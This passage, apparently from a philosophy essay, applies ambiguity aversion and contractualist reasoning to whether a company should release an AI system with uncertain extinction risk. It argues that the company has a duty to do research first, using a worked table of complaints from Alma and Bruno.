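Stefánsson's example uses two coins. The first is fair, and the second has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You are equally confident of heads with either coin, yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair one. With the fair coin, the chance of winning is certainly one half, while with the other it is either 0 or 1. Someone who prefers a sure $5 to an even chance of $0 or $10 is averse to risk about money. He says preferring the fair coin is the same attitude, applied to chances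 of winning instead of dollars.

The same attitude could apply to the finished AI system from the discussion of objective chance. In expected years, a 10% credence that it is deadly is no worse than a known 10% chance of extinction. But someone might value a chance *x* of surviving at √*x*. A known 90% chance of survival is then worth about 0.95 to her. The finished system leaves her with a 90% credence that her chance of survival is 1 and a 10% credence that it is 0, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as a known 81% chance. She would find releasing it as bad as a known 19% chance of extinction. On Stefánsson's approach, she can object to this kind of ignorance using only precise probabilities.

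Stefánsson uses the rule in an argument about how to distribute welfare. Behind the "veil of ignorance" made famous by John Harsanyi and John Rawls, people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. Stefánsson shows that if they also don't know their exact chances of ending up in each position, and they dislike ambiguity, they will choose by a broadly egalitarian theory, on which the value of one person's welfare depends partly on how others fare. He allows that utilitarians may instead conclude that rational people behind the veil don't mind ambiguity, or that the veil is a poor guide to ethics. Contractualists who follow Scanlon have another reason to doubt the veil, because it turns a conflict between Alma and Bruno into one person's gamble about which of them she will be.

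Buchak's rule is more persuasive on its own, but it concerns a choice made for one person. When two people's interests conflict, being cautious on behalf of each can be unfair to one of them. Bruno will die soon without the cure, so he may welcome an ambiguous chance. If the company assumed the lowest q in its set to protect him, it would weaken his complaint. A fairer use of the rule is to ask what each person could reasonably accept for herself, and then to compare complaints without any extra allowance for caution on either side.

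### Research that would narrow the range

Alma and Bruno might both have less to complain about if the company did more research before deciding. Suppose the disagreement over p depends on one question about the system, which a research project could settle. If the answer is reassuring, p is 0.1% and the company builds; otherwise, p is 90% and it delays. Waiting for the research lowers Bruno's chance of a cure from 5% to 4%.

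| Plan | Strongest complaint if p = 0.1% | Strongest complaint if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.04 years (Alma) | 36 years (Alma) |
| Delay | 1 year (Bruno) | 1 year (Bruno) |
| Research first | 0.2 years (Bruno) | 1 year (Bruno) |

Doing the research first is never harder to justify than delay, and it is easier to justify if the system is fairly safe. Bruno could therefore object if the company delayed and learned nothing. Building now is still slightly easier to justify under the first function, but if the research lowered Bruno's chance by less than 0.2 percentage points, doing the research first would pass under every function. Quick research can therefore create an option that the strictest response permits, where before it permitted none.

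The company's duty to investigate already follows from each person's prospect on a single probability, but it is stronger when the range of probabilities is wide enough to reverse the order of complaints. The company chose to create the risk, and it can study its system in ways that Alma can't. If it could benefit from leaving the range wide, it would have less reason to narrow it. These reasons support resolving the conflict in Alma's favour until the company has done the research it can afford.

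The duty has limits. Research narrows the range only if the people who disagree agree in advance on what its results would mean. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the answer to one of the best questions it identified would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. Each extra month of waiting also harms someone like Bruno. The company could reduce his complaint by funding other work on his disease in the meantime.

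Once the company has done the research it reasonably can, Alma can no longer object that the company kept the range wide for its own convenience. If neither complaint is then stronger on every function, permitting either option is easier to defend. But it would be better for someone other than the developer to choose, since the developer would profit from one of the options.
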